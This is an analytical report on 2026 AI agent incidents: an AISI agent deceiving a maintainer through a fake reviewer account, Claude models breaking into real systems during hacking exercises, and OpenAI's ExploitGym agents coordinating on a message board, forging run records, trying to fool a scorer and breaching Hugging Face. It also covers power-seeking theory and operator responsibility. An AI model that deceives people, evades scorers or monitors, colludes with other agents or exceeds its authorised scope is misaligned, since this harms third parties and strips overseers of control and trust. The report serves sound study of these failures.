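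AISI stresses that nobody instructed the agent to deceive. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, suggests that it was still only following orders. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. Her objection has some force, because human security testers sometimes trick a client's staff as part of the job, and AISI had not ruled this out. But permission to trick people is not an order to do it, and this agent chose the maintainer, the false reviewer and the timing. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, which studies scheming, told the same magazine that agents in the recent incidents kept choosing routes their operators had not authorised when those routes looked useful.

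### Did the agent think the maintainer was real?

The technical report leaves open how far the model realised that its targets were real people. In its public account, AISI says it cannot be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, or how far it believed it was in a fictional test, and that its analysis so far has given mixed results.

The agent did consider whether its situation was real. In reasoning quoted by iTnews, it wrote that it was more likely "actually in 2026" and that GitHub was "genuinely real". The remark about the year makes sense because a language model's training data end some time before people use it, so the current date can look invented. Yet the agent apparently still concluded that the developers were part of the exercise. It may therefore have believed that the website was real but that at least some of the people on it were staged.

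Mythos 5 has produced that combination elsewhere, though it sounds contrived. Anthropic (2026) built a simulated hacking challenge that could not be solved within its stated limits and included the kinds of behaviour AISI had seen, such as deceiving people who review code. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of its runs, a category that included faking an identity and deceiving a person. In about three-quarters of those runs it seemed to regard the whole environment as simulated. In the rest it described the infrastructure as real but dismissed those it met as bots or actors. It never took such an action after stating that both the infrastructure and those it dealt with were real. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in 31 and 33 per cent of runs. All these rates are probably inflated, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke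 bad behaviour and the models were correct that the environment was fake.

Even if the agent believed the maintainer was a scripted character rather than a volunteer, its messages were dishonest, because it had opened both accounts and so had the information that the reviewer was not independent. It is still undecided whether the agent knew it was deceiving a person. In July 2026 it either could not tell whether the maintainer was a person or did not care. An agent that lies only to what it takes for game characters would be less alarming than one that knowingly lies to people, provided that it can reliably tell the two apart.

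### Claude models told that they were in a simulation

Five days before AISI's disclosure, Anthropic published a set of incidents that raised the same uncertainty for a different reason. OpenAI had just revealed the attack on Hugging Face, and in response Anthropic searched the records of its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a Claude model had broken into the live systems of real organisations, three in total.

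Each run was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a machine on a fictional network and retrieve secret information, the "flag". Anthropic told the models in the prompt that the environment was a simulation without internet access. The models could in fact reach the internet, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the exercises. Anthropic had given its models false information, but by the conditions above this was an error and not deception, since Anthropic believed it too.

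The three models behaved alike at first. Each found that it could reach systems on the open internet, and mostly treated them as part of the exercise. Opus 4.7 and the internal research model turned to these systems after getting stuck, whereas Mythos 5 did so early in its run, following an opening suggested by a document in the exercise. The models diverged once there were signs that the systems were real:

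- Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose name matched that of the fictional target. In all four of its runs it eventually recognised that the system was real. In two it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise, and in none did it stop for that reason.
- Mythos 5 planned to publish a malicious package on PyPI, a public registry of software. Early on, it noted that on the real internet this would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026, and published the package. Fifteen real systems installed it.
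- An internal research model broke into another company's application while treating it as simulated. Later it worked out that the target had no connection with the exercise, concluded that it was real, and stopped.

Based on this evidence, Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had followed the exercise's instructions while holding a false belief about where they were.

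### Mistake of fact

Criminal law calls a false belief of this sort a mistake of fact. Someone who takes a stranger's umbrella from a restaurant, thinking it is their own, is not a thief, because theft requires an intention to take what belongs to somebody else. If they know it belongs to a stranger but don't know that taking it is a crime, they have made a mistake of law, which is usually no excuse. A careless mistake of fact generally doesn't excuse an offence that requires only carelessness, and a court may treat a person who suspected the truth and deliberately avoided checking as if they had known it.

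An investigator can use this distinction without assuming that a model could stand trial. The investigator asks what the system would have been doing if its understanding of the situation had been correct. The system in Anthropic's July account would have been solving a puzzle on a sealed network, and the AISI agent would have been fooling a scripted character in an exercise.

The excuse holds only if the system really had the belief, and Anthropic changed its mind on this point. By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* listed "motivated reasoning" among the causes. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said they were. By then, it had restarted the models from chosen points in the original runs, after editing the text they were given, and counted how often they carried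 on.

| Model | Change to the text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, about to commit to its plan | Evidence that the internet was real | Said the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but acted outside the exercise in about 45% either way |
| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the host was live on the public internet | Never continued by its original route, though it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% |
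| Internal research model, at the point where it had stopped | None | Stopped within ten actions in 5.5% |
| Internal research model, same point | Its own reasoning made to state that the situation was real | Stopped in 100% |
| Opus 4.7 | None | Acted against the real company in about 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company was a long-established business | Acted in about 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | Acted in about 23%, mostly only reading |
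| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator prohibiting access | Never acted |

Opus 4.7 had recognised that the company was real. Asked at various points in the run, it said so 89 per cent of the time, and it said that it was authorised to access the system 75 per cent of the time. It seems to have assumed that the company had an arrangement with the organisers. That is still a mistake of fact, because whether a company has given permission is a fact. The replays support this reading, since signs that permission was missing changed the model's behaviour and signs that the company was real did not. But the mistake was careless, because the model questioned its authorisation in only 1.5 per cent of replays, and when Anthropic asked who exactly had granted it, the model conceded every time that it had none.

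The excuse applies best to the internal research model, which spent a long time testing whether the internet it could reach was real and reached the wrong conclusion. It made the same mistake in three-quarters of replays of that stretch. The replays suggest that its decision to stop, which looked reassuring in July, was partly luck.

Mythos 5 has only a weak excuse in its belief that the environment was not real. Strong evidence against that belief changed what the model wrote but left its behaviour almost the same. If the belief had been driving its actions, the evidence should have made it act less. The model could also read the evidence correctly. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same outputs one at a time, they judged 79 per cent of them to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly made that judgement for about 1 per cent of its actions. Anthropic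 calls this biased reasoning and notes that the model never systematically tested whether the environment was real. In legal terms, the model resembles a person who suspects the truth and avoids checking. However, a plain statement that the host was real did stop the original plan, so the model was not wholly indifferent to whether the environment was real.

Training may partly explain this. Many training environments are simulations, and Anthropic suggests that its models may tend to conclude they are in one whenever they are unsure. In roughly one in 4,000 of Mythos 5's reinforcement learning episodes, the model excused reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour on the grounds that the websites or applications were fake, which was true in training.

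### Did Mythos 5 also deceive Anthropic?

Mythos 5's statements about being in a simulation misled its developer, Anthropic, for a time, and could have misled a program as well. Anthropic tried one of its language-model monitors on the record of the run. The monitor flagged about 1 per cent of the actions when it could read Mythos 5's reasoning and about 50 per cent when it could not.

The other two conditions are much less certain. When Anthropic described a follow-up question as a private note that operators would not read, the share of answers in which the model admitted possible real-world harm rose from 13 to 27 per cent. This suggests that the model held something back from people it expected to read its answers. But Anthropic considers the effect modest, and it found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading. There is also no sign that the model wrote its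 reasoning to reassure a reader. It may have been persuading itself to continue, and persuaded the monitor as a side effect. A model's written reasoning can also differ from what drives its behaviour, so both possibilities are hard to rule out.

The AISI agent's case is clearer because it had separate accounts for its separate stories, and it explained in its reasoning why one should seem unconnected to the other. A replay could test whether it would have done the same to someone it knew to be a real volunteer. AISI or Anthropic could restart the run just before the agent opened the second account and add a plain statement that the maintainer was a member of the public with no part in the test. The agent's mistake about the maintainer would explain a good deal of its behavior if it then gave up the plan, but very little if it opened the account anyway.

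A replay could also show how much the missing prohibitions mattered. In the PyPI run, a reminder to touch only the systems named in the task stopped Mythos 5 in 90 per cent of replays when the reminder came immediately before the next step. When three turns of the model's own work came in between, the reminder stopped it in 40 per cent. The AISI agent's campaign against the maintainer lasted more than 30 hours, so a one-sentence prohibition in its opening instructions might not have been enough to prevent it.

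## When an AI system can be said to have sought power

An AI system seeks power when it acts to gain access, resources or influence because they widen what it can do later. An investigator therefore has to establish why the system sought access, as well as that it got it. The AISI agent, for example, opened a second GitHub account so that a false reviewer could vouch for its code. An account has many other uses, and an agent that collects accounts, credentials and machines can do things its operator never planned for. But this agent may have opened the account only to post one comment.

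### Power as average attainable value

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), describes power as the kind of thing that helps many different agents pursue many different objectives in a given environment. Money, computing capacity and login details qualify, and so does staying switched on. His argument that AI systems may seek power runs roughly as follows:

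1. Some future systems will make plans, and will model the world well enough to take account of what gaining or keeping power would do for those plans.
2. Some of these systems will have objectives that their designers did not want.
3. Power is useful for nearly any objective.
4. By default, we should therefore expect such systems to seek power in ways their designers did not intend.

Carlsmith is concerned with unintended behaviour that comes from a problem with the system's objectives. An agent that requests more memory through the form its operator provides is not misaligned in this sense, however much memory it gets. The last step of the argument is open to challenge, because a system whose objective ends with one short task may have little use for power, and taking power requires effort and risks detection. Carlsmith discusses such limits as a way to control systems, but they can also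 make a system less useful.

Alexander Turner, Logan Smith and colleagues gave a mathematical version of the idea in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They measure the power of a state by how well an agent starting there could do, averaged over many goals it might have:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

A goal here is a rule that assigns a reward, R(s), to each state s. V*(s) is the largest total reward an agent could collect from state s onwards. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. E is the average over goals. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent gets that reward whatever it does next, and the fraction in front converts the total into a reward per step.

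Suppose an agent can be in one of three states: working on its own machine (Local), working on the internet (Online), or switched off after submitting its answer (Finished). It cannot leave Finished. On a sealed machine, an agent in Local can only stay there or finish. On a connected machine, it can also move between Local and Online. Each goal gives each state a reward between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The best plan is always to go straight to the reachable state with the highest reward and stay there. The highest of n such rewards averages n/(n + 1).

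| Where the agent is | States within reach | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Finished | 1 | 1/2 |
| Local, sealed machine | 2 | 2/3 |
| Local, connected machine | 3 | 3/4 |

Gaining a connection raises the agent's power from 2/3 to 3/4. Finished is the best state for half of all goals on the sealed machine but for only a third on the connected one, so a perfect planner on the connected machine would avoid finishing under two-thirds of goals. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that, in many environments, the best behaviour for most goals is to keep more options open.

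The theorem assumes that agents choose perfectly and have random goals, but trained models choose imperfectly and developers do not pick goals at random. An internet connection is also worthless for some goals. If only the Finished state carries a reward, an agent in the Local state can do equally well with or without the internet. The formula can therefore measure how much power an agent gained, but it cannot show that the agent acted in order to gain it.

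### Four ways to come by access

An agent may be powerful only because somebody granted it access. The garden machinery firm's agent could delete every customer record because the IT department had issued a credential that covered everything, and the agent had done nothing to gain that access.

An AI system may also gain access by accident. Anthropic's models could reach the internet during hacking exercises because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that supplied the exercises. The models did not seek the connection, though what they did with it has to be judged separately.

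An agent can take control of a machine to complete one task, even though that control would be useful for many others. OpenAI found an example when it reviewed its training records. An agent had to publish a post on a mock social media site with a particular time on it, but the site had no setting for this. The agent discovered that its browser ran with full administrative rights, used them to take control of the machine, and changed the timestamp.

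An agent can also take access because it would serve many later aims. If the same agent had also left itself a way back into the machine in case future tasks needed one, it would have been seeking power in the full sense. Ward and colleagues' test helps to distinguish this from taking access for one task. If the timestamp were going to be right anyway, an agent seeking control only for that purpose would have no reason to take it, but an agent seeking it for later use still would. Investigators can also check whether the agent drops the access once it no longer helps with the task, or keeps and extends it.

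Carlsmith's account covers both of these if the designers did not intend them, because in each the agent actively pursues something of general use. The report's definition is narrower and covers only access taken for what it makes possible later. This distinction is harder to draw in long tasks, because an agent that cannot predict its next obstacle has a reason to collect general-purpose access even if it has no goal beyond the task. This happened on a large scale in July 2026.

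### ExploitGym and the agents' instructions

ExploitGym is a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The agent gets a target program with a specified flaw and proves success by retrieving a "flag", a piece of data from the target. On 7 July OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, some with budgets large enough to run for days. It had switched off the classifiers that normally block hacking to measure what the models could do without them.

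The main account of the agents' behaviour comes from two researchers at METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that the instructions allowed the agents to use only the specified flaw and warned that any agent using another approach would fail. The exact wording is not public. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) lists the prompt among the things OpenAI left out of its own report.

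ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of its targets cannot be exploited through the specified flaw. OpenAI's technical report says that no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 per cent. These tasks may not all be impossible, but they made up 93 per cent of those the agents discussed with one another.

About 95 per cent of the agents involved in the attack ran on an internal research model, and the other 5 per cent on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. OpenAI had trained the internal model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, and did not intend to release it. The agents had no direct internet access and were supposed to work in isolation. But they all installed software through Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI ran internally, and Artifactory did not keep its users' activity separate.

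### The warnings of May and June

Agents had been misusing Artifactory for two months by then. On 8 May, during training, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet that relied on online files it could not reach. It tried to break out through Artifactory and failed. On 12 May another agent left a note in Artifactory asking whoever found it to upload a missing file. Other agents found notes like this the next day and began to leave their own. OpenAI had given them shared credentials for installing software, so they could do this without hacking anything. By 26 May agents were exploiting a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, partly using information from the notes. Around the same time, a team inside OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and also observed cases of forbidden internet access.

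On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run obtained administrator rights over Artifactory. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Staff traced the activity to the run and linked it to the improvised message board, but the on-call responders advised that nobody needed to stop the run. The run eventually overloaded Artifactory, which failed late on 4 July. Responders discovered the administrator-level break-in only after that failure. OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory, blocked the routes it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July.

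OpenAI does not explain the advice of 27 June. The responders did not yet know that agents had administrator rights, but they did know that agents meant to be isolated were communicating and probing the network. OpenAI writes that the leaders in charge of incident response did not know about the board or its significance, and concedes that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. The company knew of the general danger. The Stack reported that two weeks before the escape, an OpenAI engineer had publicly described the company's precautions against almost exactly this scenario.

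The delay probably affected the model as well as the security of the store. The internal model was in training while the first message board and the route to the internet existed. OpenAI later found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for using improvised channels and working around missing tools, as in the case of the timestamp. Over part of one training run, agents probed forbidden infrastructure increasingly often. Unauthorised messages did not become much more common overall, but serious ones, such as those sharing data without permission, rose sharply.

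### 8 to 13 July

At about 23:00 UTC on 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible found a new way to leave messages in Artifactory and asked for ideas. One agent that came across it wrote, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". About 1,200 agents used the board over the next five days.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to compute the correct flag for any task. They could have submitted these flags and passed. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and inferred that an automated scorer would check the record of each run and fail any agent that had obtained its flag improperly. They spent most of the following days trying to fool this scorer, but OpenAI had no such check in place.

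On 9 July the agent that had started the board passed its notes to another with the same task and a much larger budget. Wijk and colleagues call the successor PHASEONE[big]. It divided the work among other agents, and while it was active it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board. Some agents tried to swap their target programs for easier ones. Others looked for ways to interfere with the scorer or alter the records of their own runs, and eventually learned to make a record show one command while the machine ran another. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contain such false entries. All the examples Wijk and colleagues noticed were small tests, though they could have missed subtler ones.

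The agents turned to Hugging Face because its datasets might include records of other test runs with clues about the scorer. On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face users' login credentials exposed online and posted them to the board. Early the next morning, the same agent uploaded a dataset designed to make Hugging Face's servers disclose private files. Hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join in, and that afternoon one of them ran its own commands on the servers. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board at the time took part, although some may have done so only briefly. About 700 took part in all.

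By OpenAI's account, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine and copied four private code repositories. They also obtained some private data and credentials for the company's internal services. They went from running code on one server to having administrative access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. On the way, they had taken over a machine rented by a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it as a base.

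Early on 12 July, many agents stopped at the same moment, including all 11 identified as the attack's main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues do not know why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July, and OpenAI found evidence of its agents' involvement on 20 July.

### What the agents wrote about the limits

Wijk and colleagues found no case in which an agent concluded that the attack on Hugging Face was an intended part of its task. Anthropic's models, by contrast, had mistaken some of their targets for part of the exercise. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra". Another acknowledged that "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope", but continued after noting that its task was impossible and its peers were doing it anyway.

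A few agents held back. One judged the activity malicious and did not take part. Another kept using stolen access but decided on ethical grounds not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. When an agent asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset from a hijacked account, a second agent vetoed this as social engineering, and the first obeyed. But objections like these seldom changed what agents did. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

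To study motives, Wijk and colleagues had AI agents label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives, and nobody checked the labels in detail.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials in general | 66 |
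| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping peers or strengthening the collective | 21 |

The scorer was the primary motive for about 60 of the agents, and solutions or records were the primary motive for about 30, though the two motives are hard to tell apart. These figures replaced the explanation given in July, when press reports and OpenAI described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers to the test.

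### By-product, overreach or failed safeguards?

The writer Venkatesh Rao describes a dispute over the incident between people who see an early machine civilisation and security sceptics who see an ordinary failure involving poor isolation, exposed credentials and excessive privileges. Three readings between these two have more evidence to support them.

OpenAI calls the agents' actions "a byproduct of the models attempting to solve the cybersecurity evaluations". It classes them as reward hacking and attributes them to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that misled other agents. In the terms used above, this is access taken for one task. The table supports this reading of most agents' main motive, and so does the behaviour of PHASEONE[big]. That agent hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the ExploitGym targets, and it seemed to lose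 interest when other agents found no connection. An agent that wanted access for its own future use would have had reason to keep it. However, PHASEONE[big]'s transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of budget instead of losing interest.

But by 11 July most of the agents already had a way to compute their flags, and they were trying to pass rather than "attempting to solve". The difference matters because an agent searching for an answer can stop when it finds one, whereas these agents could not observe the scorer they imagined and so could never be sure they had done enough to fool it. Almost any further access might have helped. It is also doubtful that the combination of events was so rare. Several OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki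 forum for weeks* (Collins, 2026) reported on another case, which OpenAI called a "misalignment".

Wijk and colleagues put more weight on what the agents knew and how they worked together. They read the agents as recognising that the attack was out of scope, joining it anyway, and wanting to increase what the whole board could do. Some of what the agents sought was access for later use. Two-thirds of the agents in the table showed an interest in infrastructure or credentials in general. The agent that first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers reasoned that records of earlier agents' attempts at its task might contain new ideas even if all those attempts had failed. It added that it had a large budget and could "help broader ecosystem". The investigators paraphrase another agent as thinking that generic capabilities could be useful to its peers.

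Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, compared the agents to students who steal an answer key and then hunt for the surveillance footage that could expose them. *AI labs are facing an agent control problem* (Sabin, 2026) quotes her warning that more capable agents with the same motivations would "try their hardest to find holes in your security". This is a claim about a lasting disposition, and OpenAI's training records give it some support. The claim does not imply that the agents wanted power for anything beyond the test. They often reasoned about evading automated checks but rarely about evading people, and the investigators did not study whether they would have acted worse in other circumstances.

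The third reading focuses on the company's safeguards. In NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, objected that describing an AI as acting on its own shifts some of the blame away from OpenAI, because switching off safeguards was a human decision. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, quotes similar criticism from Stephen Casper of Harvard, who thought the test was neither well isolated nor well monitored. Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) takes the term "normal accident" from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who used it for the failures that complex, tightly linked systems are bound to produce eventually.

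This reading explains the access that agents were granted or found by accident. OpenAI gave them the shared credentials behind the first message board, and Artifactory let them see one another's activity. OpenAI's experiments also suggest that safeguards would have made a large difference. With the system prompt and tools it uses for customers, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100 in some tests. OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

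Poor safeguards do not explain why the agents used strangers' credentials or searched for unknown flaws in software. Cools also claims that the system "followed specific instructions", which is hard to reconcile with a prompt that ruled out every method but one. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, similarly told Stokel-Walker that the agent was asked to do something, did it, and cheated. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research replied in the same article that hacking another company was plainly not an acceptable way to do the task. He was willing to call the behaviour "rogue" because it went so far beyond what OpenAI intended, but he did not imply that the model had developed malicious goals.

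The safeguards reading mainly explains what allowed the attack and who should answer for it, so it is compatible with either of the other two readings. Those two disagree about how far the agents looked beyond their own tasks. The evidence so far suggests that most individual agents took access mainly to pass the test, and that many also valued access more generally. Only a rerun could show how many would have joined the attack if they had already been guaranteed a pass, and OpenAI has locked away the internal model.

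### Can a group seek power if its members only want to pass?

In a bank run, every customer wants their own savings back. Together they ruin the bank, but neither the individual customers nor the crowd as a whole wants that. One could likewise describe the message board as 1,200 agents who were each trying to pass a test and whose efforts happened to add up to an attack.

The comparison leaves out the division of labour. Suppose three agents in Local share the sealed machine. One gets a reward of 1 only for being Local, another only for being Online and the third only for being Finished. Two can succeed, so the average attainable reward is 2/3. If the machine is connected, all three can succeed and the average is 1. Turner and colleagues average over goals that one agent might have, but averaging over the goals that a group's members do have gives a similar measure of what access is worth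 to the group. A group with varied tasks therefore has a reason to seek general-purpose access even if each member has only one narrow goal.

The board's largest projects fit this pattern. Agents with different tasks looked for cheats that would work on all of them, built shared tools for reaching the internet and pooled stolen credentials. These agents were still less varied than the three in the example, because nearly all of them needed to pass the same scorer. They sought resources that were useful across their tasks, but much narrower than power that would help with almost any goal.

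The group itself can have sought power only if it can act for reasons. Christian List and Philip Pettit, in *Group Agency* (2011), require that a group represent its surroundings, have motivations, and act on the two together. They also argue that a group's attitudes can differ from those of its members. Suppose three agents agree that an attack is worthwhile only if the scorer's code is on Hugging Face and they can break in. One believes both. Another believes only that the code is there, and the third only that they can break in. A majority accepts each condition, but only one agent thinks the attack worthwhile. If the group settles each condition by majority vote and acts on the results, it will attack, against the judgment of most of its members.

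The board had some features of a group agent, although it did not decide by formal votes of this kind. Agents assigned work, named owners for projects, called for holds and vetoes, and changed course when somebody reported a discovery. When agents began to worry about impersonation, some introduced digital signatures. At other times they coordinated poorly. One agent allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a risky plan before going ahead, and others overwrote files despite a request to wait. The AI agents that analysed the records may also have made the collaboration look more impressive than it was.

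Some agents had aims beyond passing their own tasks. They ran experiments that were likely to ruin those tasks but would teach the others something about the scorer. Most of those recruited had little to lose, because they had little budget left or had already seen a computed flag that they thought would disqualify them. But one with a very large budget hesitated before deciding that its own chances were "maybe already near zero" and that sacrifice was rational. Another reasoned that it "should obey collective". By contrast, the agent that invented a device for reporting on the scorer removed its own copy minutes before submitting, because the device might have made it fail the task.

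The Korea Times' *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* (2026) criticises the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel for describing such episodes in terms of "agent civilizations", frustration and death. The criticism is fair about feelings, since "sacrifice" here meant risking a failed test or an early end to a run. But it leaves open what goal the agents' behaviour served, because an agent that gives up its own score to inform others is not acting only to pass.

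Training could explain the agents' cooperation more simply than an emerging society could. Nearly all the agents were copies of one model, which OpenAI had trained to collaborate, and OpenAI thinks this training carried over to channels it had not approved. Copies with the same disposition, facing similar obstacles, would tend to reach similar conclusions and trust one another's messages. An investigator can accept this and still describe the board as pursuing shared access, much as one can describe a company as pursuing a contract. On that description, we would expect members to pass on what they find and take over one another's unfinished work, and both happened repeatedly. The description fit less well after the coordinators stopped on 12 July, when activity dwindled and no one revived the attack. But so many other agents stopped with them that this is a poor test.

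On 19 July, in a separate test, agents running on a different internal model found secret keys and code that the earlier agents' activity had left in Artifactory. They used these to regain administrator rights, then took control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure.

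## When the agent's act is really its operator's

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face even though their instructions allowed them to use only one specified flaw. In other incidents, a person wanted more or less what the agent did, or left it running in a way that made some harm likely. News reports tend to call all of these agents "autonomous", which gives readers little idea of how much the person decided.

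Direction is the extent to which a human's instructions determined what an agent did. The human may be the operator or the user, and is often both. The table shows five degrees of direction, using the example of the garden machinery firm's agent deleting the customer table.

| Degree | What the human does | What the agent settles |
|---|---|---|
| Sets the goal and the means | Orders the agent to delete the table | Little beyond the wording of the command |
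| Sets the goal only | Asks for the import to be finished by five o'clock | How to finish it |
| Sets a standing role | Tells the agent to look after the database and leaves it running for weeks | Which tasks to take on, and how |
| Forbids the act | Rules out deleting records without approval | Whether to keep to the rule |
| Is absent | Has left the firm, where nobody knows the agent is still running | Everything since the last instruction |

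These degrees apply to individual acts, so one incident can involve several. For example, an agent may be following an order when it opens a database and disobeying one when it deletes all the data.

### What moves an act towards the operator or away

If an agent comes up with the idea of deleting 60,000 records, and an employee reads the request and approves it, the deletion is largely the employee's. But people can only approve what they can see. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, points out that people authorise tasks, while safety checks usually cover single operations and the harm appears in the outcome. A log could therefore contain 47 approvals even though nobody approved the result.

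Knowingly tolerating an agent's act also makes it more the operator's, though less than ordering it does. OpenAI's responders came close to this on 27 June, when they advised against stopping the run despite knowing about the message board. They tolerated the messages but not the break-in, which they had not yet discovered.

A clear prohibition makes an act less attributable to the human, provided that the agent receives it and still has it when it acts. Huang describes a researcher at Meta, Yue, who asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest emails to delete and to do nothing until she told it to. The agent's memory system dropped that instruction, and the agent began deleting her messages in bulk. It kept going despite the stop commands she sent from her phone, until she ended the process manually. The deletions were plainly not Yue's act. At first the agent was not knowingly disobeying her either,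 because it no longer had the instruction, so much of the responsibility for the deletions lies with whoever designed the memory system. It is harder to explain by the lost instruction why the agent kept deleting after she told it to stop.

Interference by an outsider has a similar effect. If a stranger plants an instruction that makes a firm's agent delete everything in a database table, the stranger has directed the deletion. The legal consequences of authorising an act are a separate matter.

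### Espionage with an AI doing most of the work

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a hacking campaign that relied on Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work.

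The attackers chose a target and entered it into a framework they had built. The framework split the attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate in isolation and passed them to several copies of Claude. The attackers told Claude that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. Claude then scanned the target, found flaws and wrote code to exploit them. A human reviewed the findings and decided whether to go ahead. Humans also approved the use of stolen credentials to move deeper into a network and made the final decisions on which data to take.

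Anthropic gives typical times for two stages. Each break-in took Claude 1 to 4 hours and the human 2 to 10 minutes. Each theft from a database took Claude 2 to 6 hours and the human 5 to 20 minutes. The human's share of the time was therefore between 1 and 14 per cent.

PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* reports that security specialists, including Dan Tentler, doubted the estimate. It is hard to tell what the percentage measures. Anthropic's blog post, quoted by PC Gamer, applies it to "the campaign", but the full report applies it to tactical work, which excludes choosing the targets and building the framework. Anthropic based the estimate on the speed, volume and pattern of requests to Claude, and could not see what the attackers did elsewhere. They probably had a lot to do, because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes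 invented them. For example, it claimed to have obtained credentials that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results. Some of the automation was also ordinary software in the framework, which tracked each attack and moved it from one phase to the next. The report doesn't include the data an outsider would need to recalculate the figure.

This dispute hardly affects whose act the espionage was. The attackers picked the victims, lied to Claude about the purpose and approved each escalation, and all of that would still be true if Claude had done only half the work. Claude did choose many of the means, such as which flaw to exploit, but the attackers adopted those choices when they approved them. The campaign therefore lies between the first two degrees. In other incidents, an agent may do only a small part of the work but make the one harmful decision itself.

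A Spanish case from September 2026 raises the same issue with much less evidence. Parker (2026), in *AI That Acts Alone Doesn't Decide Alone*, describes the first time an organisation notified Spain's data protection agency of a data breach by an AI agent. According to the organisation, which Parker doesn't name, a third party used an agent that logged in, looked for further weaknesses by itself, changed personal data and viewed invoices. Parker argues that an agent can choose the means of an attack and carry it out without having chosen its purpose. That is sensible, but the attacker's instructions are not public and the agency still has to analyse the organisation's account, so nobody outside can yet say whether the attacker ordered this intrusion or only set a broad goal.

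### The agent that attacked a maintainer

In February 2026 an account called "crabby-rathbun" proposed a small performance improvement to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the library, closed the proposal. The account replied with a link to a blog post that accused him of prejudice and "gatekeeping". Willison (2026) concluded at the time that the post's author was an agent running on OpenClaw. The agent, called MJ Rathbun, had searched Shambaugh's earlier contributions and used them to portray him as a hypocrite.

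It was reasonable to doubt that an agent had done this alone. A person annoyed by the rejection could have ordered the post, or written it and attributed it to the agent. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* called MJ Rathbun an "alleged AI agent" and noted that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had contained a lot of human activity presented as AI behaviour. Nobody could ask the operator, either. The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents* reported that no one had claimed responsibility and that the agent was still active on GitHub.

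The operator came forward anonymously in the middle of the month. As The Decoder reported, he called the project a "social experiment" to find out whether an agent could contribute to open-source software without human intervention. He said he had neither commissioned the post nor read it before the agent published it, and he apologised to Shambaugh. Longterm Wiki's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* summarises Shambaugh's blog post about the disclosure, which describes an agent that ran on a schedule with minimal supervision and used models from several providers.

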